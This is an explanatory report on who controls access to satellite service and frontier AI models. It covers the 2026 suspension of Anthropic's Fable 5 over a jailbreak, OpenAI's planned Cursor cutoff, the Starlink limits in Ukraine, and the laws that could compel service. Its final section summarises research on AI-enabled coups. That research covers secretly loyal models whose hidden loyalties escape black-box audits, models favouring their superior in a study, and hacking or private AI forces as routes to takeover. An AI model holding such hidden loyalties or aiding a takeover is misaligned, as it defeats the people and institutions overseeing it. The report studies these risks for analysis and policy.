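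On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The directive required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. It did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

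Geofencing, which SpaceX uses to restrict Starlink, would not have helped Anthropic much, because the directive also covered foreigners living in the United States. The government decided that foreigners should lose access, but Americans lost it too because Anthropic could not check which users were foreigners.

The government was concerned that users could get around Fable's safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. According to CyberScoop, Amazon had alarmed the administration with a report in which it claimed to have jailbroken Fable's cybersecurity capabilities. Amazon has close ties to Anthropic, since it hosts Claude, invests in the company and was a founding partner in Glasswing.

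Anthropic disputed the danger the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the directive gave no details of the national security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. This was essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

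Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak before the launch and found none. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, so it also monitored use and kept customer data for 30 days to catch attacks that got through. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases.

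Anthropic's argument is persuasive if it described the jailbreak accurately, but that description comes from Anthropic itself, which wanted its product restored. The government did not have to publish a technical case that others could test. Anthropic wrote that it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts, and that this directive did not meet that standard. The company had no hearing before the directive took effect. Afterwards it negotiated with the White House and the Commerce Department, without its customers taking part.

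On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept Fable 5 blocked. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the government cared most about knowing who the users were, because it could approve a short list of organisations but not the whole public.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, about 18 days after turning it off. In return for its release, Anthropic added new safeguards against jailbreaks and promised government partners access to future models before release. The Decoder also lists a round-the-clock team to monitor jailbreak reports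 and a scheme for outside researchers to submit them. The company was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks. Such a standard could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as an escalation in the American use of export controls. The law firm told developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, a future order could exclude foreigners without disrupting American customers. That would also make such orders easier to maintain, because American businesses would no longer be pressing the government to lift them.

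### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a tool that helps programmers write software with AI models, including models from several outside developers. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy the company that makes Cursor for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it would not provide new models, including Astra, before then.

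OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it was cancelling its contract with Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days.

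OpenAI acknowledged that the developers using Cursor were the people most affected. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that they could still connect supported OpenAI models with their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to OpenAI. They would then have gotten the models directly from OpenAI instead of through SpaceX. That would have been inconvenient, but much less serious than losing the only available service.

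OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since it sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor. IDC described the withdrawal as turning access to models into a competitive instrument. OpenAI's evidence about earlier breaches lends some support to its stated reason. But the withdrawal would also have weakened a competitor, and a contract clause about changes of ownership does not require OpenAI to prove that the new owner has done anything wrong.

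On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it reversed the cutoff, announcing an agreement to give Cursor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the agreement contained stronger protections governing how SpaceX could use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The reference to outputs suggests that OpenAI feared SpaceX would train competing models on them. SpaceX had said in June that it was training a model jointly with Cursor.

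Neither company has explained the protections in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether the protections solved the problem OpenAI described in August. Clubic relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses about other motives. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted to protect an expensive purchase and perhaps gain OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

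OpenAI's notice gave SpaceX much more time than SpaceX's users in Ukraine had in October. OpenAI published its reasons and a date, and continued the existing service while the two companies talked. SpaceX could also offer OpenAI something in return. But ordinary software developers who depended on Cursor had no contract with OpenAI to supply it and no place in the negotiations.

### SpaceX as supplier, customer and competitor

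The Cursor agreement made SpaceX a customer of OpenAI for some products and its competitor in others. Much of SpaceX's AI business now involves similar dealings with competitors. It has competed with other developers since absorbing xAI, and it bought Cursor to get a coding tool that could rival those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. It also rents data centres to Anthropic. Clubic, again citing TechCrunch, puts Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year, about four-fifths of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

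AI developers train new models and answer customers' requests in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips with the power and cooling to run them. If SpaceX withdrew a large part of this computing capacity, Anthropic might have to limit how much people could use Claude or delay its next model. Replacing the capacity could take a long time, because other data centre owners have their own customers and new sites take time to build.

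SpaceX has less precise control over Claude than over Starlink, where it can cut off a single customer. It leases computing to Anthropic and could reduce the total available, but Anthropic would still decide which of its customers to serve with what remained. Reducing the supply would also cost SpaceX a very large income, so both companies have reason to continue the arrangement even though they compete. If that changed, the lease would determine how much warning Anthropic got.

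The combination matters more because SpaceX is hard to avoid in several markets. A rival satellite network may have to buy launches from it. A developer that rents SpaceX's data centres may be competing with its Grok models, and a programmer using Grok Build gets other companies' models through SpaceX's software. Musk has voting control over the whole group, so he can decide how each part treats a competitor. There is no evidence in the Cursor dispute or the Anthropic lease that SpaceX threatened to use one business to win concessions in another. But OpenAI's first response to the purchase shows that a developer may distrust the whole group because of what one part has done.

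### The licence for data centres in orbit

SpaceX also wants to put its computing in space. On 30 January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, for a system of up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. According to the FCC's public notice (2026), SpaceX described the system in its application as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the full power of the Sun. The FCC invited comments and objections until 6 March and set 23 March as the deadline for final replies.

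The FCC approved SpaceX's orbital data centre system, now called Starmind, on 25 November. The satellites could have sunlight almost all the time and would not need land or a grid connection. They would fly between 500 and about 1,002 kilometres up and exchange data by laser with one another and with the Starlink network, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). Radio links would serve as a backup for controlling them. According to Mathur's *Data centres in space?*, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said that moving computing capacity off the Earth would help keep the United States ahead in what he called superintelligence.

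SpaceX has to put the first satellite into service by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, half of the million by November 2038 and all of them by November 2040. The 2035 target is about nine times the size of today's Starlink constellation. If the new satellites lasted five years, like the longest-lived Starlink ones, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year just to maintain a fleet of one million. Amazon's satellite business, Leo, questioned whether SpaceX could deploy so many and suggested it might take centuries. Carr had rejected that criticism in March, months before the decision, and pointed to the company's pace of launches.

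Amazon competes with SpaceX and has reason to oppose the licence, but its doubts about the numbers are fair. No one has shown that computing in orbit on this scale would be cheaper than on the ground. For some years, SpaceX's influence over other AI developers will come from its data centres on Earth.

If Starmind works, a developer that rented it could depend on SpaceX for the chips, the connection to them and the rockets that launch replacements. The developer could not send its own engineers to the machines or ask a local court to seize them. The conditions that Voice&Data describes cover the schedule, radio frequencies and interference, but not how SpaceX should treat a competitor that rents its orbital computers. The FCC is considering other companies' proposals for data centres in space, which could eventually give customers a choice.

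The licence went through an open procedure in which SpaceX's rivals saw the application, filed objections and had months to argue before the decision. Anthropic's customers had no comparable opportunity before they lost Fable 5 on the evening the directive arrived.

### Rival developers and open-weight models

Losing access to a model does less harm if a user can quickly get a similar one. This was possible for many tasks in 2026. When Fable 5 went offline, customers could use Anthropic's older models or go to OpenAI. Programmers on Cursor could choose among models from several developers. Large organisations take longer to switch because they have to test a new model and rebuild software around it. The Pentagon, for example, needed about seven months to replace Claude.

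Switching to a rival helps less when all the leading developers restrict the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back their strongest cyber capabilities because they feared the same kind of misuse, so a security team that one company turned down might well have been refused by the other. Switching between American developers also doesn't protect a foreign customer from the US government, because the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same directive it sent Anthropic.

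Open-weight models offer more independence. Anyone can download them and run their own copy, so an export order to the developer does not take the model away from existing users. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models.

Open models trail the leading ones by about four months, so users denied a leading model need not be shut out permanently. An organisation that could not get a leading model in April could expect an open one of similar general ability by about August, as long as open developers kept up the same pace and continued to publish. This also gives each developer less power over its customers, because a threat to withhold a model is much less effective if an equivalent will soon be free.

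Open-weight models do not protect a user who loses service today and has nothing else installed. Downloading a model may take hours, and the user also needs enough powerful chips to run it and people who can make it work with existing systems. An army that wanted to rely on an open-weight model in a crisis would have to buy the hardware and test the model beforehand. Even then, it would have to accept a somewhat weaker model, and it might be unwilling to use one from a rival country. Organisations that rent computers would still depend on the company that owns the machines.

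Four months is also a long time in cybersecurity, since Glasswing members found their 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks. If an organisation outside the group waited for an open model, attackers would have many opportunities before it began searching its own code, especially if some attackers had stolen or built a comparable tool. Epoch's figure is an estimate for general ability, so open models could be further behind at finding vulnerabilities. The gap would be wider still if a developer kept its best model private for months before anyone outside could measure it.

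If the same estimate is right and open developers match a model's hacking ability in four months, attackers will then have that ability too, without the safeguards or monitoring. By restricting access, Anthropic and OpenAI can give defenders a few months to make repairs, but they cannot keep the capability from attackers for much longer. How much this delay helps depends on how many organisations are allowed to use the restricted model.

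## What existing law can require of satellite operators and AI developers

Ukraine had no legal way to make SpaceX restore its connections in October 2026, and foreign customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June were in much the same position. Governments regulate both industries, but mostly to prevent collisions, radio interference, dangerous products and the transfer of technology to enemies. A few American laws let the president compel a company to provide a service, but no other government has comparable powers over SpaceX or Anthropic.

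### Space treaties and radio frequencies

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic international law on space, and Ukraine, Russia and the United States are all parties to it. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. Ukraine could therefore complain to Washington if SpaceX broke the treaty. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) explains that states hand authorisation and supervision to specialised agencies.

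But Ukraine would struggle to name a rule that SpaceX broke by slowing its service. The treaty commits states to using space for the benefit of all countries, which is too general to oblige an operator to connect a particular army's drones. A companion agreement from 1972 makes states pay for injuries and property damage caused by their space objects, but not for a lost internet connection. Only governments can bring these claims, and Ukraine would have to bring its claim against the United States, which it relies on for intelligence.

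The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates the use of radio frequencies. A company that wants to run a low-orbit constellation needs a government to file with the ITU on its behalf, and other governments can object that the new signals would interfere with theirs. The filing process offers no remedy for Ukraine's complaint, which was that it had too little signal.

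ITU rules also require a transmitter, including a Starlink terminal, to have a licence from the country where it operates. Iran complained under this rule about smuggled terminals. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran and asked the United States and Norway, which had both filed for parts of the Starlink system, to have the terminals disabled. Starlink was still working in Iran in January 2026. The rule favoured a government that was trying to cut its people off from the internet, and the ITU could not enforce it.

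### What an FCC licence controls

The FCC has much more direct power over SpaceX because the company cannot legally run its satellites from the United States without an FCC licence. The licence sets a constellation's frequencies, signal strength and orbits, and how the operator must dispose of old satellites. Competitors and astronomers have fought SpaceX over all of these. In 2021 the FCC let the company move about 2,800 planned satellites from above 1,100 kilometres down to about 550, although rivals warned of collisions. In March 2025 the FCC waived its limits on signal power for SpaceX over objections from AT&T and Verizon. Phenomenal World argues that SpaceX often gets what it wants because it holds much of the data the regulator needs to judge what is safe.

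None of these disputes was about which customers SpaceX must serve. The FCC licenses transmitters because two on the same frequency can interfere with each other and make both useless. That risk does not depend on which customers the operator accepts.

A separate set of American rules governs how "common carriers", such as traditional telephone companies, treat their customers. A common carrier has to serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, may not discriminate unreasonably, and needs the FCC's approval before it discontinues or impairs service to a community. Ukraine lacked this protection in October. But the rules do not cover broadband internet, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's latest attempt to extend them to it. They also apply only to communications within the United States or between it and another country, so even if they covered Starlink, they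 would probably not cover a link between a Ukrainian operator and a drone over Kherson.

The FCC could try to write a duty of continuous service into a future licence, since it has to decide whether each licence serves the public interest. But its usual sanctions are fines and revocation, and revoking SpaceX's licence would disconnect the users the duty was meant to protect.

### Licences to serve a territory

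Every government can decide whether a satellite company may sell service on its territory. It can require the company to use local ground stations, block certain content, or give notice before ending service. Brazil's court orders against Starlink showed that a country with a valuable market can enforce its terms.

This power works best before a country depends on the service. Taiwan's regulators, for example, could demand a notice period from Starlink in return for an exemption from the ownership cap, and would lose little if the company refused. Ukraine has less leverage because it already depends on Starlink.

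A local licence also has little effect on a service bought through another government, because the supplier's main obligations are to that government. Ukraine's Starshield connections are bought this way.

### Sanctions, export controls and contracts

Sanctions and export controls can bar a company from serving someone, and the government that imposed them can make exceptions, but neither the restrictions nor the exceptions require the company to serve anyone. When the Treasury loosened its sanctions on Iran in 2022, SpaceX became freer to connect Iranians but had no duty to do so.

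Sanctions may also have affected the refusal near Sevastopol. A 2014 executive order bans American companies from supplying services to Crimea unless the Treasury authorises them. Musk said in 2023 that SpaceX would have needed the government's approval to turn Starlink on there, and that he would have done it if President Biden had told him to. This makes the refusal look less like Musk's free choice, though it differs from his earlier explanation that he feared escalation. Washington could have removed the legal obstacle if it had wanted the attack to go ahead, but Ukraine could only request access.

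Export controls likewise could stop Anthropic from offering Claude Fable 5 but could not require the company to offer it. When the Commerce Department lifted its order, Anthropic was free to restore the model and chose to do so because it wanted the business.

The most common source of a duty to keep providing service is a contract. Rubio described Ukraine's access to Starlink as a matter of private commercial contract, according to UA.News' *US senators urge probe into Starshield restrictions for Ukraine*. The Starshield contract is with the US government, whose standard terms for commercial purchases require the supplier to keep performing during a dispute. If SpaceX's contract includes that clause and promised service without a speed limit, the Pentagon could have insisted on full service in October and settled the dispute later.

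Fakti.bg's *Конгресмени поискаха връщане на Starlink за Украйна* reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Hegseth to explain in writing by 5 November the legal basis for the restriction and the conditions under which SpaceX may limit the service. Ukraine is not a party to the contract, and American courts rarely let an outsider enforce a government contract merely because the outsider benefits from it.

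### The president's emergency powers over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president much stronger powers. If he proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, he may close radio stations within American jurisdiction or put them under the control of a government department, which must compensate the owner. The law's definition of a radio station is broad enough to include Starlink's American ground stations, and probably also its satellites, since SpaceX operates them from the United States under an American licence.

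A president who wanted to end the October speed limit could have threatened to use this power. The threat alone might have been enough, given how much SpaceX earns from federal contracts. Taking over the network would be harder, because the government would need SpaceX's engineers to run it, and the company could challenge the takeover in court. No president is known to have used section 706 on a satellite constellation.

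The same section could harm Ukraine, because it also lets the president close stations to preserve American neutrality. An administration that wanted to stay out of a war could use this power to end service to one of the armies fighting it. Another part of the section lets the president give defence messages priority over other traffic, but only on common carriers and only while the United States itself is at war.

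### The Pentagon's commercial space reserve

The Pentagon has tried to secure wartime service through advance agreements. Its Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve (CASR) is modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines lend aircraft to the military in a crisis. The military last activated that fleet in 2021 to evacuate people from Afghanistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force’s Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*. Companies join CASR voluntarily and agree in peacetime how much extra capacity they will provide in a conflict, and at what price.

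Musk's refusal to enable Starlink near Sevastopol influenced the Space Force's plans for a commercial reserve. Defense News' *Space Force plans to award 20 contracts for commercial reserve by 2026* (2024) reported that officials were writing contract clauses for "denial of service" cases, in which a company declines to provide its service during a war. Such a clause could turn a discretionary cutoff into a breach of contract. The officials planned to award five contracts in 2025 and about 15 more in 2026.

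The programme has grown more slowly than planned and does not yet cover communications. The Space Force announced its first six operational contracts on 22 October 2026, while Ukraine was still reporting limits on Starshield. All six, worth $1.37 million in total, went to companies that track satellites and debris, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force names first six CASR space tracking firms*. Officials are considering expanding next to satellite communications, launch, and satellite tracking and control.

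Communications are harder to include because suppliers have more to lose. Colonel Tim Trimailo, who runs the Space Force's commercial office, told DefenseScoop in January 2026 that satellite communications was a global business "worth trillions of dollars" and more complicated than other fields. His office had begun to reconsider whether to include it. A communications company that promised the Pentagon its spare capacity might have to take that capacity from paying customers during a war. Its satellites could also become targets. The Pentagon has completed a study of how to cover such losses, Defense Daily's *As U.S. Space Force CASR Gets Underway* reported, but has not decided whether to pay for them.

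It is also unsettled whether the US government could make a member of the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve (CASR) cut off its other customers during a conflict, a power known as "shutter control". The Pentagon might want this to stop an enemy from buying satellite images of American troops. If it applied to communications as well, a foreign army could lose its service because the United States was at war somewhere else. CASR could then protect the Pentagon from a supplier's refusal while making service less secure for allied customers.

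### Laws on AI developers

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers must document how they build these models. If a model is among those that pose the greatest risks, its developer must also test it, reduce the dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

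The Commission can therefore take a dangerous model away from Europeans, but it cannot make a developer keep a safe one available. If the US government repeated the Fable 5 order today, the Commission could not require Anthropic to keep serving Europe. A developer that dislikes the AI Act can also leave the European market. The act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives even less protection to an army that loses access.

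American states have concentrated on disclosure. California requires frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. California and Illinois have also passed laws on outside audits of developers' safety work. State attorneys general or regulators enforce these laws. A bank that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing could read the company's published safety rules but could not use them to demand to be included.

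In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage state AI legislation by ordering the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Want to Keep Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). Sean Conway, a former chief lawyer of the agency that distributes the money, told the outlet that the condition might be unconstitutional. The order could weaken oversight of developers' safety work, but customers would not lose any right to service, because these state laws don't give them one.

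In September 2026 Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, since no court can enforce it. Even a binding version would have done little for Cursor's users or the organisations outside Glasswing, because the promises concern how developers control their models, not whom they must supply.

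These rules may make sudden restrictions more likely. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw is expected to act quickly, and the easiest response is often to switch the model off or limit what it will do. A duty to keep serving users would have to allow these restrictions. Existing laws avoid this conflict because they protect the public from harmful models and give dependent users no rights of their own.

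Competition law comes closest to imposing a general duty to supply. In the European Union, a dominant company may have to deal with a rival that cannot do business without its product. American courts recognise a much narrower version of this duty. But a customer would have to prove that no substitute existed, and a case can take years. Programmers using Cursor could choose among several developers' models, so OpenAI's planned withdrawal would have been hard to challenge on this ground.

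### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 applies to both industries. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and to prioritise them over other work. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the act's powers during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly to prioritise contracts for vaccines. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and Title VII lets competitors make voluntary agreements. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Trump used the provision on voluntary agreements to boost munitions output during the Iran war.

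On 22 October 2026 members of Congress from both parties asked Hegseth to extend the Starshield contract and restore Ukraine's full service. They also asked him to consider using Title I, as Fakti.bg's *New battle in Washington over Starlink* reported. They wrote that such decisions "should not be left solely to the discretion of a private provider".

Title I would suit that purpose well. The Pentagon already bought the service, and *US senators demand Pentagon probe into Starshield disruptions in Ukraine*, published by Yeni Şafak, reports that senators from both parties wrote that Ukraine had previously been entitled to unlimited speeds. The government could have placed a priority order for the same service, and SpaceX could hardly have claimed that it didn't offer it. The government has the legal tools to compel satellite service, and in October it chose not to use them. *Who Controls the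 Kill Switch?*, an opinion article on the American site HotAir, is therefore probably wrong about satellite service when it claims that the Pentagon has built critical functions on infrastructure it cannot legally compel.

Applying Title I to AI models is more contentious. The objection that the act does not cover software is fairly weak, because it covers "services" broadly enough to include work for national defence programmes. If the Pentagon wanted Claude in its existing form ahead of Anthropic's other customers, the order would resemble one for trucks or vaccines. In 2023 the Biden administration used another part of the act to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, but this required them only to provide information, not to supply anything else.

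But Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the DPA to get Claude without the company's two remaining limits on its use. The regulations for priority orders let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms and that an unrestricted Claude was a product it had never sold. The government could have answered that the company already gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave other customers, so its terms were negotiable. The government could also have changed the regulations, which are easier to amend than the act.

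Forcing Anthropic to change the model's behaviour would be harder to justify. Anthropic could drop a contract term quickly, but if Claude itself refused certain military requests, the company would have to train a new version that complied. The government would be ordering the company to develop something, and would have trouble checking that Anthropic had done the work willingly and well. The company might also argue that the First Amendment protects its decisions about how a model answers. No court has decided these questions. A narrow order for an existing model would probably survive a challenge, but an order to retrain one would be much less likely to.

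The president must also consider such an order necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Congressional Research Service adds that he must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires those findings for controls on the general distribution of a material to civilians, so they might not be needed for a single order of satellite capacity.

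A pending House bill would narrow Title I further by confining it to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The United States has many declared emergencies in force at any time, and the president can declare more, so the change might limit him less than it appears.

It is also unclear how long the act will last. Most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that the stopgap spending law Trump signed that month extended various expiring powers until 11 December, but the article does not mention the DPA. In late October a tracker by the law firm Akin listed a presidential determination on petroleum under the act, and the lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth that month assumed he could use the act. It therefore probably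 remained in force, but only temporarily.

### The home government's interests

Almost all the laws that could compel SpaceX to provide service are American. Only the president can invoke section 706 or Title I of the DPA, only the Pentagon can enforce its Starshield contract, and only American agencies can lift American sanctions. Any of these powers could have helped Ukraine in October, but only if the Trump administration had wanted to use it. If the order to slow Starshield came from the White House, as Reuters' sources said, Ukraine would have had to seek protection from the government that gave the order.

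This problem would exist even with a friendlier president. American officials have to weigh an ally's needs against the risk of a wider war, their own forces' demand for capacity and the wishes of American voters. They may reasonably decide not to support a strike that Ukraine considers essential. A president who ordered SpaceX to connect every Ukrainian mission would also make the United States more directly responsible for those missions. Legal control by Washington would make the decision more accountable to Americans, but not to Ukrainians, who cannot vote in American elections.

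Congress offers foreign governments another route. Focus.ua's *Миллиардные контракты SpaceX под угрозой* (2026), citing CNN, reported that Himes, who is expected to lead the House intelligence committee from January 2027, plans to withhold money for SpaceX's national security projects until the company and the administration meet certain conditions. He told the director of national intelligence that his committee could not fund government systems that the government would not fully control. Withholding the money could put real pressure on SpaceX, but Himes's main concern is American control, which would not prevent a future president from restricting Ukraine's access. Appropriations also take months, while Ukraine's interceptor crews needed their links back the same night.

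The imbalance is similar for AI. No allied government could reverse the order that cut its citizens off from Fable 5. The European Union can fine Anthropic and exclude it from a large market, which gives it more influence than Ukraine has over SpaceX. But if American law forbade Anthropic to serve Europe, the company could not satisfy both. It would almost certainly obey American law, because American courts have power over its executives, most of its staff and much of its computing.

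## How control of advanced AI could be used to seize power

A law restrains a president or a company only if judges, officials and soldiers act on it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that advanced AI could make many of these people unnecessary. A small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power in an established democracy.

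Their argument is a forecast about AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They wrote in April 2025 that such systems would be far more capable than any that existed, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

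### The people a ruler depends on

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell someone about it. AI that did their work and always obeyed would remove this check. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that matched human experts, if each copy needed no more computing than a human brain.

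In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why soldiers' cooperation matters so much. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. If nobody objects, a small part of the army may be enough. This rarely works in mature democracies, because soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Automated forces would not have that loyalty unless someone built it into them.

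The reported Kherson shutdown of 2022 shows how employees can check a company leader's power by refusing orders or disclosing them. Musk's order went to an engineer, Michael Nicolls, who told colleagues "We have to do this", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*. Nicolls could have refused, and people who knew of the order later described it to Reuters. If an AI system that obeyed only Musk had run the network, he would not have needed an engineer, and there might have been nobody to tell reporters. But even with people involved, the check was weak, since service reportedly went off and the public did not learn of the order for almost three years.

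### Systems loyal to one leader

Forethought calls an AI system "singularly loyal" if it serves one person or a small group ahead of the law or the institution that uses it. Someone could build such a system without planning a coup. In one Forethought scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so some of the robots would carry out an illegal order.

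Managers at an AI company might reject ethical limits on the AI that replaces their engineers because the limits slow its work. The system would then do anything that was not clearly illegal, which could include building a hidden loyalty into the next model.

A better rule is hard to write because leaders do have legitimate authority. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally, and an AI system would have to choose between them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved a milder version of this problem. A commander wants a model that does not refuse during an operation, but soldiers also protect a constitution by refusing illegal orders. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause would not have permitted a coup, but it would not have made a model recognise an unlawful order either.

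Some early evidence suggests that models can favour a superior without being trained to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. In some trials the company was about to miss an income target, and the cut would have secured the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The study told every model to be objective but varied whom it reported to. With the bonus at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 for models reporting to an outside auditor.

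The gap of 3.8 points is small and statistically uncertain. Three of the eight models did not significantly favour the bonus even when they reported to the chief executive, and the panel did not include the strongest models of 2026. Helping a manager earn a bonus is also very different from helping him overthrow a government. Still, the result suggests that instructing a model to be objective may not stop it from serving its superior.

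### Hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Forethought considers company leaders the most likely to create one. A chief executive could replace his staff with obedient AI and tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would design later ones, and eventually even weapons that the military had tested and approved could be secretly loyal to him.

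In 2025 the authors thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the work would require many people. They expected it to become easier once AI did the research. Outside testers might also have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, or too little access to its training data. That access could matter. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside tests mostly missed a loyalty the researchers had built into small models, while checks of the training data caught it.

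Experiments like this show that a hidden loyalty is possible, but they don't show that a company could pass one on through several generations of models into an army. Davidson himself doubts that it would carry over into military systems. He expects a future military to use hundreds of specialised AI systems in complicated combinations, so a company's general model would have to design them all in a way that left the company in control. Military reviewers, who already worry about Chinese spies, might notice that the systems had been designed this way.

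### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

An advantage in AI could help someone seize power even if no army had automated its weapons. If everyone had equally good AI, people could use it to stop one another from seizing power, but Forethought expects access to narrow. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies will be able to compete, and governments may merge the remaining projects for security reasons.

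Access to the most capable models could also become limited to fewer people within each project. A company may keep a dangerous model from the public and most of its employees, but a chief executive could demand an unrestricted copy to work faster, and a president could demand one on national security grounds. If AI also replaced the researchers, fewer people would know what the newest model could do. Either leader could then use the model to plan how to get AI systems loyal to them adopted elsewhere, or to hide such loyalties so that weaker AI could not find them.

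### Routes to a takeover

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and also considers how AI could assist older methods:

| Route | What would happen | Must the military already use autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Weapons obey one leader even when his orders are illegal | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | Weapons obey someone outside the chain of command | Yes |
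| Hacking | A group with far better cyber capabilities disables some weapons and takes over others | Yes |
| Secret build-up | AI and robots design and manufacture a private force | No |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | AI helps a leader with strategy, propaganda and surveillance, and replaces officials who might object | No |

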